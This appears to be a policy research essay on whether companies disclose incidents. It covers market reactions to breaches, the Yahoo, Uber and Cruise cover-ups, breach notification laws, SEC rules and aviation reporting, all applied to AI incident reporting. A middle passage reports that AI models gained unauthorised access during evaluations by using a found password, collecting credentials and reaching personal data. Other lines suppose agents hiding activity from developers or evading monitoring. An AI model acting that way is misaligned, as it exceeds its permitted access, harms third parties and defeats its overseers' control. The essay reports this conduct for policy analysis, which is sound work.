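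*The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) covers 776 news reports of attacks on US-listed companies between 2012 and 2022. Shares fell by an average of 0.15% on the day of the news and 0.30% over three days. Over 11 days they fell by 0.39%, but this was no longer distinguishable from chance. The average company in the sample was worth $206 billion, so a 0.15% fall comes to $309 million. A manager might well fear a loss of that size, although a large company's shares often move by more than 0.15% on a day with no news.

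Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, doubt that cyber incidents generally lower share prices. Across 167 incidents, they found a three-day fall of about 0.9%, which was weakly significant under an ordinary statistical test. But that test assumes that different companies' shares move independently and that the news doesn't make them more volatile. After they corrected for both problems, the fall was indistinguishable from zero. Data breaches stood out, with an average fall of 1.3%. The average loss in those cases was $1.9 billion and the median was $105 million, so a few very large companies account for most of the average.

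Customers may react more slowly than investors. Maréchal and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Lending, Minnick and Schorno in which breached companies' shares were still 3.5% behind after a year. The banks among them lost deposits and the other companies lost sales. A three-day event study captures such losses only if investors foresee them.

### Yahoo

In late 2014, hackers working with Russian intelligence officers stole data on about 500 million Yahoo accounts. The SEC later found that Yahoo's security team knew within days and told senior managers and lawyers, but the company did not tell investors for almost two years. In July 2016, Verizon agreed to buy Yahoo's internet business for $4.83 billion. In the contract, Yahoo denied knowing of any significant breach.

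Yahoo disclosed the theft on 22 September 2016, while the sale was pending. Its market value fell by about $1.3 billion, or 3%, but much of Yahoo's value came from its stake in the Chinese company Alibaba, so the fall may have had other causes. In December Yahoo announced a second theft, from 2013, which it said had affected more than a billion accounts and later said had affected all three billion. In February 2017 the two companies cut the price by $350 million, about 7%, and agreed to share some of the legal costs. The sale closed that June.

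Concealment explains at most part of the $350 million often quoted as its price. The discount covers both thefts, and Yahoo seems to have learned of the larger one only in late 2016. Verizon would also have wanted a discount for 500 million stolen accounts if Yahoo had told it at the start. But because Yahoo concealed that theft, Verizon learned of it only after signing a contract that contained a false statement, which put Yahoo in a poor position to bargain.

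### Uber

In autumn 2016 two hackers copied data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers and demanded money. They wrote to Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, ten days after he had testified to the Federal Trade Commission about an earlier breach. Uber paid them $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report software flaws, and had them sign agreements containing the false statement that they had taken no data.

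Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in August 2017 and announced on 21 November that hackers had taken the data of 57 million people. The Wall Street Journal reported that Uber had told SoftBank, a Japanese company then negotiating a large investment in Uber, about the breach roughly three weeks before the announcement. Uber said it had a duty to inform a potential investor, even though its information was incomplete.

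SoftBank still invested after Uber disclosed the breach, taking a stake of about 15% in January 2018, mostly at a valuation some 30% below Uber's previous one. The press had reported months before the disclosure that SoftBank wanted a discount of roughly this size, so the breach probably explains little of it. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony, and a judge later sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine.

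An AI developer raising money may have to tell investors about its incidents, as Uber did, even if the state keeps its incident reports secret. A careful investor will ask about incidents before buying shares, and a false answer could be fraud. Confidential reporting therefore protects a developer least when it is most worried about funding.

### Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then began pulling over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the time staff met regulators the next day. The staff planned to show them a video of the crash without describing it. According to the law firm Cruise later hired to investigate, a bad internet connection interfered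 with the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said that the cars were not safe for public roads and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company laid off about 900 people in December. A year later, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. That left Honda without a partner for the robotaxi service it had planned to launch in Tokyo in early 2026.

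### What the companies paid for

| Company | Cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | $35 million SEC penalty (2018) | Hiding the 2014 breach from investors |
| Yahoo | $80 million settlement with shareholders (2018) | Misleading them about breaches |
| Yahoo | $117.5 million settlement with users | Mostly the breaches themselves |
| Uber | $148 million settlement with all 50 states and Washington, D.C. (2018) | Late notice and weak security |
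| Cruise | $112,500 penalty from California's utilities regulator (2024) | Withholding information about the crash |
| Cruise | $1.5 million penalty from the federal road safety agency (2024) | Incomplete crash reports |
| Cruise | $500,000 criminal fine (2024) | A false report to that agency |
| Cruise | A reported $8 million to $12 million settlement with the pedestrian | The crash |

Cruise's penalties for misleading regulators total about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a company of its size. Losing its permits was far more expensive, but a complete account on 3 October might not have saved the permits, because the department also had doubts about the cars themselves. GM pulled out 14 months after the crash, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The concealment probably made Cruise's recovery much harder, but it would be wrong to attribute the whole $10 billion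 to what happened in one meeting.

People also know about these cases because the concealment failed. If a company hid a breach in 2016 and was never found out, no one can record any losses that resulted.

### Who could hurt an AI developer

AI developers depend on fewer partners than most of the companies in these studies. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, relays Reuters reporting on a confidential version of the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. In 2025, 47% of the company's revenue came through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google, up from 11% in 2023. Both companies also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it. Two unnamed customers each provided another 12% of revenue, and most large customers have no long-term contract. At 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, losing one of those two unnamed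 customers would have cost Anthropic about $550 million a year, hundreds of times the largest fine in New York's law.

Anthropic can't cut its spending as quickly as its customers can cut theirs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that the company's huge cloud commitments would squeeze its margins if demand slowed. A developer in that position has reason to worry about even a modest loss of customers.

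Amazon and Google would find it harder to leave. They have put tens of billions of dollars into Anthropic, and they earn about 16 cents on each dollar of its sales through their platforms. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also says that its non-voting shares belong mainly to strategic business partners, who can't use them to vote out directors after an incident. A partner could still apply pressure by giving Anthropic less computing power or promoting its models less. It might also prefer that an incident stay quiet, because bad news would reduce the value of its stake.

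Anthropic lost a very large customer in February 2026, when President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. The company had refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute and of customers who may delay or forgo purchases. The fear of losing government business is reasonable, but this dispute was not about disclosure, so it doesn't show that reporting an incident would lead to such a loss.

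### An incident report in a share prospectus

In the public version of its prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that one model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

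American investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out material facts, so hiding an incident is much riskier for a company about to list, even though it has every reason to look safe. The disclosure was also easy to miss. The risk factors run to over 90 pages by Mills's count and 69,800 words according to an accompanying chart, compared with 15,600 words in Meta's filing. A stolen password also looks minor next to their warning that AI could pose existential risks to humanity.

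Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who treats safety failures as an operational risk. He expects them to lead to legal liability, slower deployments or weaker trust among business customers, and he tells investors to look for material safety incidents in the prospectus. An investor who shares his view may worry more if the company leaves an incident out than if it reports it.

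### Trust or punishment

Investors stayed interested in the AI industry after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as still moving "neck and neck" towards share listings. This rules out investors leaving in large numbers, but not smaller losses. Partners who decide not to sign a contract don't usually announce it. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025, and a company growing at anything like that rate could lose a tenth of its customers without outsiders noticing.

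None of the event studies above measures how much AI developers fear disclosure. They cover listed companies, most of which were victims of hackers. A developer whose own agent breaks into someone else's computers is more like Cruise than like a retailer that had card numbers stolen, and the developer's customers might reasonably worry that the agent will attack them next.

Some people argue that prompt disclosure builds trust. Maréchal and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Gordon, Loeb and Sohail in which companies that voluntarily published information about their security had higher market values than companies that didn't. But those companies were mostly describing precautions, which makes a company look much better than admitting a failure does, and well-run companies may publish more. SoftBank's decision to invest in Uber shows that an investor can hear about a breach and stay, but it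 doesn't show that investors reward companies for disclosing one.

The evidence that investors and partners punish disclosure is also mixed. Amir and colleagues note that lawsuits follow almost every data breach, whether or not the company disclosed it voluntarily, so a company can avoid them by keeping a breach hidden. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that shares fell further at companies with strong privacy policies, perhaps because investors had expected better of them. A lab that advertises its safety could suffer in the same way. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali also found that shares fell 0.79% over three days for a company's first reported attack, but did not clearly fall for later ones. If AI incidents follow that pattern, investors would punish a developer's first disclosure most.

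The fear that investors will punish disclosure looks exaggerated for ordinary incidents. Investors barely react to most of the attacks that companies disclose, and the effect fades within days or weeks. This is less reassuring about the worst incidents, because companies seem to volunteer those less often, and nobody can observe how investors would have reacted to the ones that were never disclosed.

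A stock market listing will make the question easier to study, though one company's share price won't answer it. Suppose Anthropic lists at $2 trillion, the valuation in the Wallstreetcn headline, and its shares typically move by 3% a day. Over three days, movements of about 5% would be normal, so an incident would have to reduce the company's market value by roughly 10%, or $200 billion, before a researcher could confidently attribute the fall to it. A fall of 0.3%, the average for cyberattacks, would cost shareholders $6 billion but be too small to distinguish from normal movements.

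## What data breach notification laws have achieved

In February 2005, California was the only US state with a breach notification law. That month, the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had bought their personal details. The criminals had also bought the details of roughly 110,000 people in other states, but ChoicePoint notified them only after a public outcry.

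All 50 US states and the EU now have data breach notification laws, and researchers have had two decades to study them. The laws have clearly led to more disclosure. The evidence that they reduced harm is weaker, and companies have found ways to comply while telling people very little.

### More reports, but not everywhere

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), received about 3,300 breach reports in the year from April 2017 and about 14,000 in the first year of the GDPR, according to its *GDPR: One Year On* (2019). The number of breaches can hardly have quadrupled in a year, so the new duty to report them probably caused most of the increase.

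Data breach reports are still rising. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) counts an average of 443 a day across the European Economic Area and the UK in the year to late January 2026, up 22% from 363 a day the year before. The law firm isn't sure why, but suggests the causes may include more cyberattacks, more press attention and newer laws such as NIS2 and DORA, which may have made companies think harder about reporting in general.

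The differences between countries are enormous:

| Country | Reports in the year to 27 January 2026 | Reports per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 39,773 | 223.8 |
| Denmark | 9,982 | 167.1 |
| Ireland | 5,906 | 112.9 |
| Germany | 34,467 | 41.0 |
| UK | 10,603 | 15.5 |
| France | 9,335 | 13.7 |
| Italy | 2,465 | 4.0 |
| Romania | 249 | 1.4 |

DLA Piper had to extrapolate some of these figures, including those for the Netherlands, Germany and Italy, from part of a year, but no plausible correction would close a gap this wide. The law is nearly the same in all eight countries. If Italian and Dutch organisations had the same number of breaches per person, and the Dutch reported all of theirs, the Italians would be reporting fewer than 2%. The Dutch may also be reporting thousands of misaddressed letters that Italians would consider too trivial to report. The Netherlands had a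 head start, because its breach reporting law took effect in 2016, two years before the GDPR. Whatever the causes, a 72-hour legal deadline is a poor guide to how many reports a regulator will get.

Regulators' counts leave out unreported breaches. The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* can capture some of these because it asks organisations directly. Among businesses that had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, 40% told someone outside the organisation about the most disruptive one, but they rarely told a regulator. Of the 204 businesses that told anyone beyond their IT or security provider, 26% told a bank or card company, 6% told the police and 2% told the ICO. The ICO figure for charities was higher, at 16%.

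These figures are not rates of lawbreaking, because about half of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing, and the GDPR doesn't require a company to report a scam email that fooled nobody. When asked why they hadn't reported, 72% of businesses said the incident wasn't significant enough, and 10% said they didn't know whom to tell. One charity that had paid a fraudulent invoice told interviewers, "I didn't know I had to report it." Another 5% of businesses thought reporting would make no difference, and 3% had dealt with the breach internally. Fear of fines or bad publicity wasn't among the most common answers, but a manager who is concealing a serious breach from the regulator may not admit it in a government survey either.

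### What listed companies told investors

The SEC's Item 1.05 has required US-listed companies to disclose material cyber incidents since December 2023. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), a law firm's review of the rule's first year, counts 26 companies that reported incidents under it. Only seven named a material impact in their first filing, and two more did so in an amendment. The other 17 filed under the heading "Material Cybersecurity Incidents" without identifying a material impact.

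Some of these companies were probably being cautious. Hunton's *An Update on the SEC's Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* noted early on that several companies had described incidents that didn't seem financially material to them. Others said they didn't know yet. V.F. Corporation, which owns The North Face, wrote in December 2023 that it had not determined whether its incident was reasonably likely to affect its finances materially. SEC staff asked for more information, and V.F. amended its filing a month later with further details of the attack but no additional material impact.

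In May 2024 a senior SEC official discouraged companies from using Item 1.05 for incidents they hadn't found to be material. He suggested Item 8.01, a catch-all for other events, which is voluntary and has no deadline. Companies took the advice:

| Period | Companies using Item 1.05 | Companies using Item 8.01 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to the SEC statement in May 2024 | 17 | 6 |
| After the statement, to the end of 2024 | 9 | 28 |

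The change made Item 1.05 filings more meaningful, since five of the seven companies that immediately named a material impact did so after the statement. It also gave companies a respectable way to disclose an incident without deciding whether it was material, which is the decision that triggers the reporting deadline. In March 2026 the medical device maker Stryker disclosed an incident under Item 8.01, saying it had not yet determined whether the impact was material. The next day it published an update on the disruption to its operations. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a data vendor, notes that no Item 1.05 filing followed.

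*Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) used a language model to classify nearly 293,000 filings by what they described instead of by the item number the company had chosen. It found that companies have filed roughly two thirds of cyber incident disclosures under items other than 1.05 since the rule took effect. This isn't concealment, because investors still hear about those incidents. But anyone who counts Item 1.05 filings to see how many serious incidents occurred will miss most of the disclosures.

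The number of companies that have used Item 1.05 is uncertain. compliancehub.wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity 8-K Disclosure Two-Year Tracker 2026* (2026) cites a Debevoise count of 29 companies by May 2026, which would mean only three new ones in about 15 months. edgar.tools' *Cybersecurity Disclosures* lists 48 companies and 71 incidents by June. The second count looks more plausible, though the two may differ partly because they treat amendments and repeat filings differently. Both counts are small for a market with thousands of listed companies.

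Companies that filed did so reasonably quickly. According to Debevoise, the median company in the first year filed 4.5 business days after *detecting* the incident, and nearly half filed within four. A few much slower companies raised the average to 7.9 days. These figures are mildly reassuring about deadlines that, like this one, start at the company's own determination. However, they cover only companies that decided to file, so they leave out any company that never reached a determination.

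Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) write in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that the SEC's disclosure rule, combined with strong enforcement, "seems to have worked", because companies now disclose incidents faster and in a form that is easier to compare. They may be right about the form, as investors had no standard place to look before 2023, but evidence of strong enforcement is harder to find.

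### Identity theft and security spending

The best-known study of harm is *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011). They used identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009. Because states adopted their laws in different years, the researchers could compare the change in complaints in states that had just adopted a law with the change elsewhere over the same period.

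Suppose, to use invented numbers, that complaints rise from 100 to 113 per 100,000 people in a state that adopts a law, and from 100 to 120 in states without one. Without the law, complaints would presumably have risen to 120 in the first state too, so the law reduced them by about 6%, even though they rose after it was adopted. The method removes the effects of permanent differences between states and of trends that affect the whole country. It can't remove the effect of something else that changed in a state at the same time, such as a new police unit for fraud.

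Romanosky and colleagues estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. This benefit is modest, and the estimate is fragile. It was just under 2% in an earlier version of the paper, which used fewer years of data. Most victims don't know how the thief obtained their data, and many never complain to the FTC. Breach letters also commonly tell people how to contact the FTC, so a law could increase complaints while reducing thefts, in which case the true benefit would be larger than the estimate.

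Later studies broadly agree that the average effect is small. Bisogni and Asghari (2020), in *More Than a Suspect*, examined breaches and identity thefts from 2005 to 2017 and found that notification laws slightly reduced the rate of identity theft. They also found that states with more breaches had more identity theft mainly because they had more people.

Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2023) is the most useful study for designing a new law because it estimates the effects of different provisions separately. It compares each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier complaint rates had followed a similar path. Requiring companies only to tell consumers had little effect on identity theft reports, as did letting consumers sue. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator as well reduced the reports by about 10%. Requiring companies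 to report even low-risk breaches increased identity theft reports by about 4%.

The 10% figure is encouraging for the AI laws, which rely on reports to regulators, but it doesn't show how the regulators contributed. They may have investigated careless companies, or companies may have become more careful just because they would have to write to an attorney general. The 4% increase is harder to explain, since a letter about a harmless breach shouldn't help a thief. People who receive many pointless letters may stop reading them and miss the one that matters, or the letters may prompt more complaints. States that chose broad laws may also have differed in other ways that the comparison missed.

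Breach notification laws could reduce identity theft because people who are notified freeze their credit, or because companies improve their security to avoid having to send notices. The identity theft studies can't separate these two effects, so a few researchers have looked directly for changes in security. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, measured security by the age of the software on companies' web servers. Old versions often contain known flaws, and outsiders can see which version a server runs, so the measure doesn't rely on what companies say about their security budgets. He found that the laws led companies to use only slightly newer software.

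Server software is one small part of security, and a company may have spent its money on encryption or staff training instead. Ashraf and Sunder (2023) report a more positive result in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* They found that investors demanded a lower return from companies after the laws were introduced, which they attribute partly to managers reducing cyber risk. However, a lower cost of capital is only indirect evidence of better security. Taken together, the studies indicate that the laws probably raised security spending somewhat but are unlikely to have transformed it.

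### How companies soften bad news

Companies that have to announce a breach can still choose the day. In *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions* (2022), Foerderer and Schuetz found that US-listed companies tended to announce breaches on days when other news was likely to dominate the media. Many state laws made this easy by requiring notice "without unreasonable delay" rather than by a fixed date. If the tactic works, the small falls in share prices found in some event studies may partly reflect the companies' timing.

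A short, fixed deadline gives a company fewer days to choose from when reporting an incident, unless the company decides when the clock starts. Other news that day would matter for a lab's public blog post about the incident, but not for a confidential report to a state AI office.

Managers may also make up for one forced disclosure by holding back others. *The Unintended Cost of Data Breach Notification Laws* (Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg, 2024) found that crash risk, meaning how prone a company's shares are to sudden large falls, rose after states adopted breach notification laws. The paper interprets this as managers hoarding bad news, which keeps the share price too high until they can't hide any more and everything comes out at once.

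This evidence is indirect, since nobody observed a manager hiding anything. The laws also protect a state's residents wherever the company is based, so a company's home state only roughly indicates when a law first affected it. The result is in some tension with Ashraf and Sunder's, because investors would normally demand a higher return from companies whose shares are more likely to crash. The idea still deserves attention in AI, because a lab that has to report deception by a model might become more guarded about the near misses and odd test results it now publishes voluntarily.

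More often, companies soften the wording. In *You 'Might' Be Affected*, Zou, Danino and colleagues (2019) analysed 161 breach letters to consumers. Most were long and hard to read, and many played down the danger with phrases such as "no evidence of misuse", which a company can truthfully write without having looked for any.

In January 2021 the American bank Flagstar published a filing saying that it had "no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information". The SEC later alleged that the bank had learned the day before that attackers had taken customers' names, addresses and social security numbers. Flagstar corrected the statement after 15 days and later paid a $3.5 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. According to Debevoise, the SEC found that the people who decided on disclosure had received regular updates about the attack, but that the bank's procedures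 didn't specify who should judge whether an attack was material or how to judge it.

A company can also meet its deadline with a report that contains almost nothing and choose when to add the rest. Item 1.05 requires a company to amend its filing within four business days of learning the missing information. According to an analysis in the National Law Review (2025), companies don't disclose when they learned it, so nobody outside can check whether they were on time. In many amendments, companies report only that operations have resumed and that the impact was not material. The American AI laws are even more lenient because they make amendments optional.

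Companies give only general warnings when a rule asks for nothing more specific. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes research on the cyber risk warnings in listed companies' annual reports. These warnings used to be associated with later breaches, so investors could learn from them. The link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began publishing warnings whether or not they were especially exposed. Warnings about AI may be becoming less informative in the same way. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

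### Too many reports

The GDPR also leads companies to over-report. A company must report a breach unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk, and a cautious lawyer will rarely confirm that within 72 hours. In the GDPR's first year, the ICO closed more than 12,000 breach cases and found that over 82% required no action from the organisation. DLA Piper describes Europe's regulators as "inundated" and wanting fewer reports so that they can concentrate on serious cases.

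The European Commission's proposal to require reports only of high-risk breaches would reduce the large number of reports. Kesari's results support this higher threshold, at least for data breaches. The Commission also proposed one form and one portal for breach reports under the GDPR, NIS2, DORA and other rules, so that a company would report once and the authorities would share the report. Some privacy advocates called the wider package a "death by a thousand cuts". The shared portal seems the safer of the two reforms, because it reduces paperwork without any loss of information.

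Critics who make these complaints overlook that a low threshold makes it easier to spot firms that don't report. If a regulator receives 40,000 reports a year, a large hospital group that never sends any will stand out, but it wouldn't if the threshold produced only five. Frontier AI has so few developers that this comparison would be crude, but a state office could still notice that one lab had reported 30 near misses and a similar lab none.

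### Fines for late notice

Published cases suggest that regulators seldom fine companies for reporting late, though Europe has no official count and some authorities keep their fines confidential. European regulators imposed about €1.2 billion in GDPR fines in the year to January 2026, but the cases DLA Piper describes concern weak security, unlawful use of data and transfers abroad, not late reporting. The German regulator, for example, fined a telecommunications company €30 million for weak checks on customers' identities, in a case that began without any reported breach.

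Two older fines were for late reporting rather than for the breach itself. In December 2020 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting a software bug late and documenting it badly. Staff at Twitter's American parent had assessed the bug over the Christmas holidays and had taken several days to inform the Irish subsidiary, which was legally responsible. The commission held that the subsidiary should have known sooner, so slow internal communication did not excuse the delay. The Dutch regulator fined the travel site Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a theft of customer data 22 days late.

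Both companies had reported themselves. A regulator can easily prove that a report was late, because the report usually contains the dates, but it can't fine a company for a breach it never hears about. If only late reporters get caught, companies mostly learn from enforcement that reporting late is worse for them than not reporting at all.

The more recent cases are more relevant to the problem of empty reports. In December 2024, six years after a breach of Facebook accounts, the Irish commission fined Meta €251 million, one of the ten largest GDPR fines in DLA Piper's list. Most of that was for the design of Facebook's systems. Only €8 million was for leaving out information that Meta could and should have included in its breach report, and €3 million was for poor records of the breach. The GDPR allows fines of up to 2% of worldwide turnover for breaking the reporting rules, or $200 million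 for a company with $10 billion in revenue, so regulators could fine firms much more than they do.

On rare occasions, American regulators have penalised companies solely for reporting an incident late. In May 2024 Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, agreed to pay the SEC $10 million because its subsidiaries hadn't told the agency promptly about an intrusion into its network. The company had spent four days investigating before it concluded that the intrusion was trivial, but the rule for exchanges requires them to notify the SEC immediately unless they can immediately conclude that the impact is minimal.

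New York's Department of Financial Services, which will house the state's new AI office, already has a 72-hour reporting rule for cyber incidents at financial companies. In August 2025 it fined Healthplex, a dental insurance administrator, $2 million for several failings around a phishing attack, including reporting it more than four months after it happened. The AI law's maximum penalty for a first failure is $1 million, half the Healthplex fine.

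The SEC has enforced Item 1.05 much less actively. By May 2026 it had brought no case for a late or inadequate filing under the new rule, according to compliancehub.wiki, and the $3.5 million Flagstar penalty concerned events from before the rule. In its most ambitious cyber case, against the software company SolarWinds, a judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024 and the agency dropped the rest in November 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* reports that lawyers still expect the agency to scrutinise companies' cybersecurity disclosures. Strauss and colleagues seem to be referring to letters from SEC staff when they describe "strong enforcement". Staff sent 14 in a review of Item 1.05 filings in the summer of 2024. Letters may be enough to make listed companies comply, because their lawyers dread receiving them.

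### What carries over to AI

A company that hides a breach relies on the thieves not to expose it. They can reveal it by selling the stolen data, using it for fraud that banks can trace, or publishing samples to force a ransom. In November 2023 the ransomware gang ALPHV even complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the lending software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the gang's attack. The SEC's new disclosure rule was not yet in force.

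Lessons from data breaches should apply fairly well to AI agents that break into other companies' servers, since those incidents also have outside witnesses. But when a model deceives its developer internally, there is no fraud or ransom note to alert outsiders. The studies above measured the effects of disclosure laws where companies already faced a fair chance of exposure, so they are not evidence of how the same laws would work where that chance is close to zero.

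Researchers could also check the effect of breach laws because identity theft victims complain to the FTC whether or not a company has disclosed a breach. No comparable record exists for AI agents that evade monitoring, so researchers couldn't check AI incident reporting laws in the same way.

Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and compared them with the SEC filings of 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. For 1,901 incidents, there were filings from both before and after. The test was lenient because a filing only had to warn of the same type of risk. Even so, in half of the cases the company never mentioned that type of risk, before or after the incident. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the press or to elections.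 Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

This result is partly unsurprising, because SEC rules require companies to disclose what matters to investors. A company also has little reason to announce an incident that newspapers have already covered, as they had most of the incidents in these databases. The comparison is more informative about how the choice of legal test affects what companies disclose. When Google changed its search algorithms in 2024 and independent Turkish news sites lost 60% to 80% of their traffic, Alphabet's investors had no obvious losses, and its filings mention no such risk. Companies disclose harms to outsiders in these filings mainly when someone can sue or fine them for those harms.

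Strauss and colleagues still want the SEC to add an item for AI incidents to its form for reporting cyber incidents. The item would cover incidents such as systematic model failures, major outages and errors that require fixes for many customers. They acknowledged in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic would be exempt because they are private companies. Listing their shares would end that exemption, but they would still only have to report material incidents. An agent briefly hiding its activity from its developer could easily not count as material, since investors in a $2 trillion company may not care about a single incident in a test environment.

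The state AI laws avoid that test by tying the duty to report to danger rather than to investors' interests. They also send reports to regulators, the feature that had the best results in Kesari's study. But they don't require letters to the people affected, as breach laws do. In ChoicePoint's case, those letters caused the outcry that led the company to notify everyone else affected.

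## What aviation, medicine, cars and workplaces show

Other industries have tried reporting rules that data breach laws lack, including immunity for people who report quickly and deadlines that start when an allegation is made, before it is proven. Researchers have estimated how many events went unreported in several of these industries.

### Measuring what nobody reported

To estimate a reporting rate, researchers need a second source of information about the same events, preferably one that people compiled for their own reasons. An injured worker, for example, files a compensation claim to get paid, whether or not the employer has told the safety regulator about the injury. If workers file claims for 200 amputations in a year and the regulator has reports of 50 of them, employers reported a quarter.

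The second source is often incomplete too, but the overlap between the two sources can be used to estimate the total. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. Suppose an agency has 60 incident reports and outside researchers have found 40 incidents, ten of which are also in the agency's files. The agency has a quarter of the incidents the researchers found. If it also has a quarter of all the others, its 60 reports imply about 240 incidents in total. The method requires the two lists to be independent. If both contain mainly the most spectacular incidents, they will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The estimate will also be too low if companies report some incidents only because researchers are about to publish them.

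When researchers can't match individual events, they have to compare rates. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) does this for two eye medicines sold by the researchers' employer, a Mexican drug company. It compares the side effects people reported unprompted, per 10,000 daily doses sold, with those in a study that actively followed patients, per 10,000 daily doses used. If the first rate were 2 and the second 40 (invented figures), people would be reporting about 5% of side effects.

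A second source also helps to explain why a count is rising. Aircraft in the United States hit birds and other animals thousands of times a year, and reporting these wildlife strikes is voluntary. The trade publication AIN's *Wildlife Strike Reports Continue to Increase* gives 1,851 reported strikes for 1990 and 11,399 for 2013, a 6.2-fold rise. Reported strikes that damaged the aircraft rose only from 340 to 605. If the true number of strikes had grown 6.2-fold, damaging strikes would probably have reached about 2,100 in 2013.

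Damaging strikes are a useful check because they are harder to overlook than minor ones, as a mechanic has to repair the aircraft. If people reported damaging strikes equally well in both years, and these made up a constant share of all strikes, the true number of strikes rose about 1.8-fold. The overall reporting rate must then have risen about 3.5-fold to explain the rest of the increase.

The second assumption is doubtful, since AIN also reports that the birds involved had become smaller on average. Smaller birds do less damage, so the damage figures may understate growth in the true number of strikes. Still, the pattern continued after 2013. The FAA's *Annual Wildlife Strike Report* counted a record 17,228 strikes in 2019, while damaging strikes had fallen from 743 in 2000 to 710.

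Richard Dolbeer, the wildlife expert behind the earlier figures, estimated that 47% of wildlife strikes from 2009 to 2013 were reported, up from 42% before, according to ISHN's *Planes v. wildlife* (2015). He concluded that mandatory reporting wasn't necessary because the voluntary reports were enough to track national trends. His conclusion is reasonable with 11,000 reports a year. But if only ten serious AI incidents happened in a year and half went unreported, the other five would be too few to show any trend, and the missing ones might be the worst.

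Adjusting the number of reports for how widely people use a product is a weaker check. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, serious drug reactions reported to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than outpatient prescriptions. Wider use explains only part of the rise. The drugs may have become more dangerous or doctors more willing to report, and prescription numbers aren't enough to tell which.

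### Immunity for pilots who report within ten days

Pilots can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) without giving the regulator evidence against themselves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, created the programme in 1975 but has NASA run it. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that a third party would keep reporters anonymous and so increase the flow of information.

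Suppose a pilot strays into closed airspace by mistake and sends NASA a report six days later. A strip at the top of the form has his name on it. NASA stamps the strip with the date and posts it back to him without keeping a copy, then removes anything else in the report that could identify him. NASA passes urgent safety information to the FAA without his name. Two months later, the FAA identifies him from radar data. The FAA can still find that he broke the rules, but it won't fine him or suspend his licence once he produces the stamped strip.

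This arrangement lets pilots stay anonymous and still prove that they reported. The FAA promises not to ask NASA for the reports, and says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. The FAA can still investigate anything it learns from another source, so some enforcement continues.

The waiver has several conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and didn't show that the person lacked the competence to fly.
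- The FAA hasn't found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person reported within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware or should have become aware of it.

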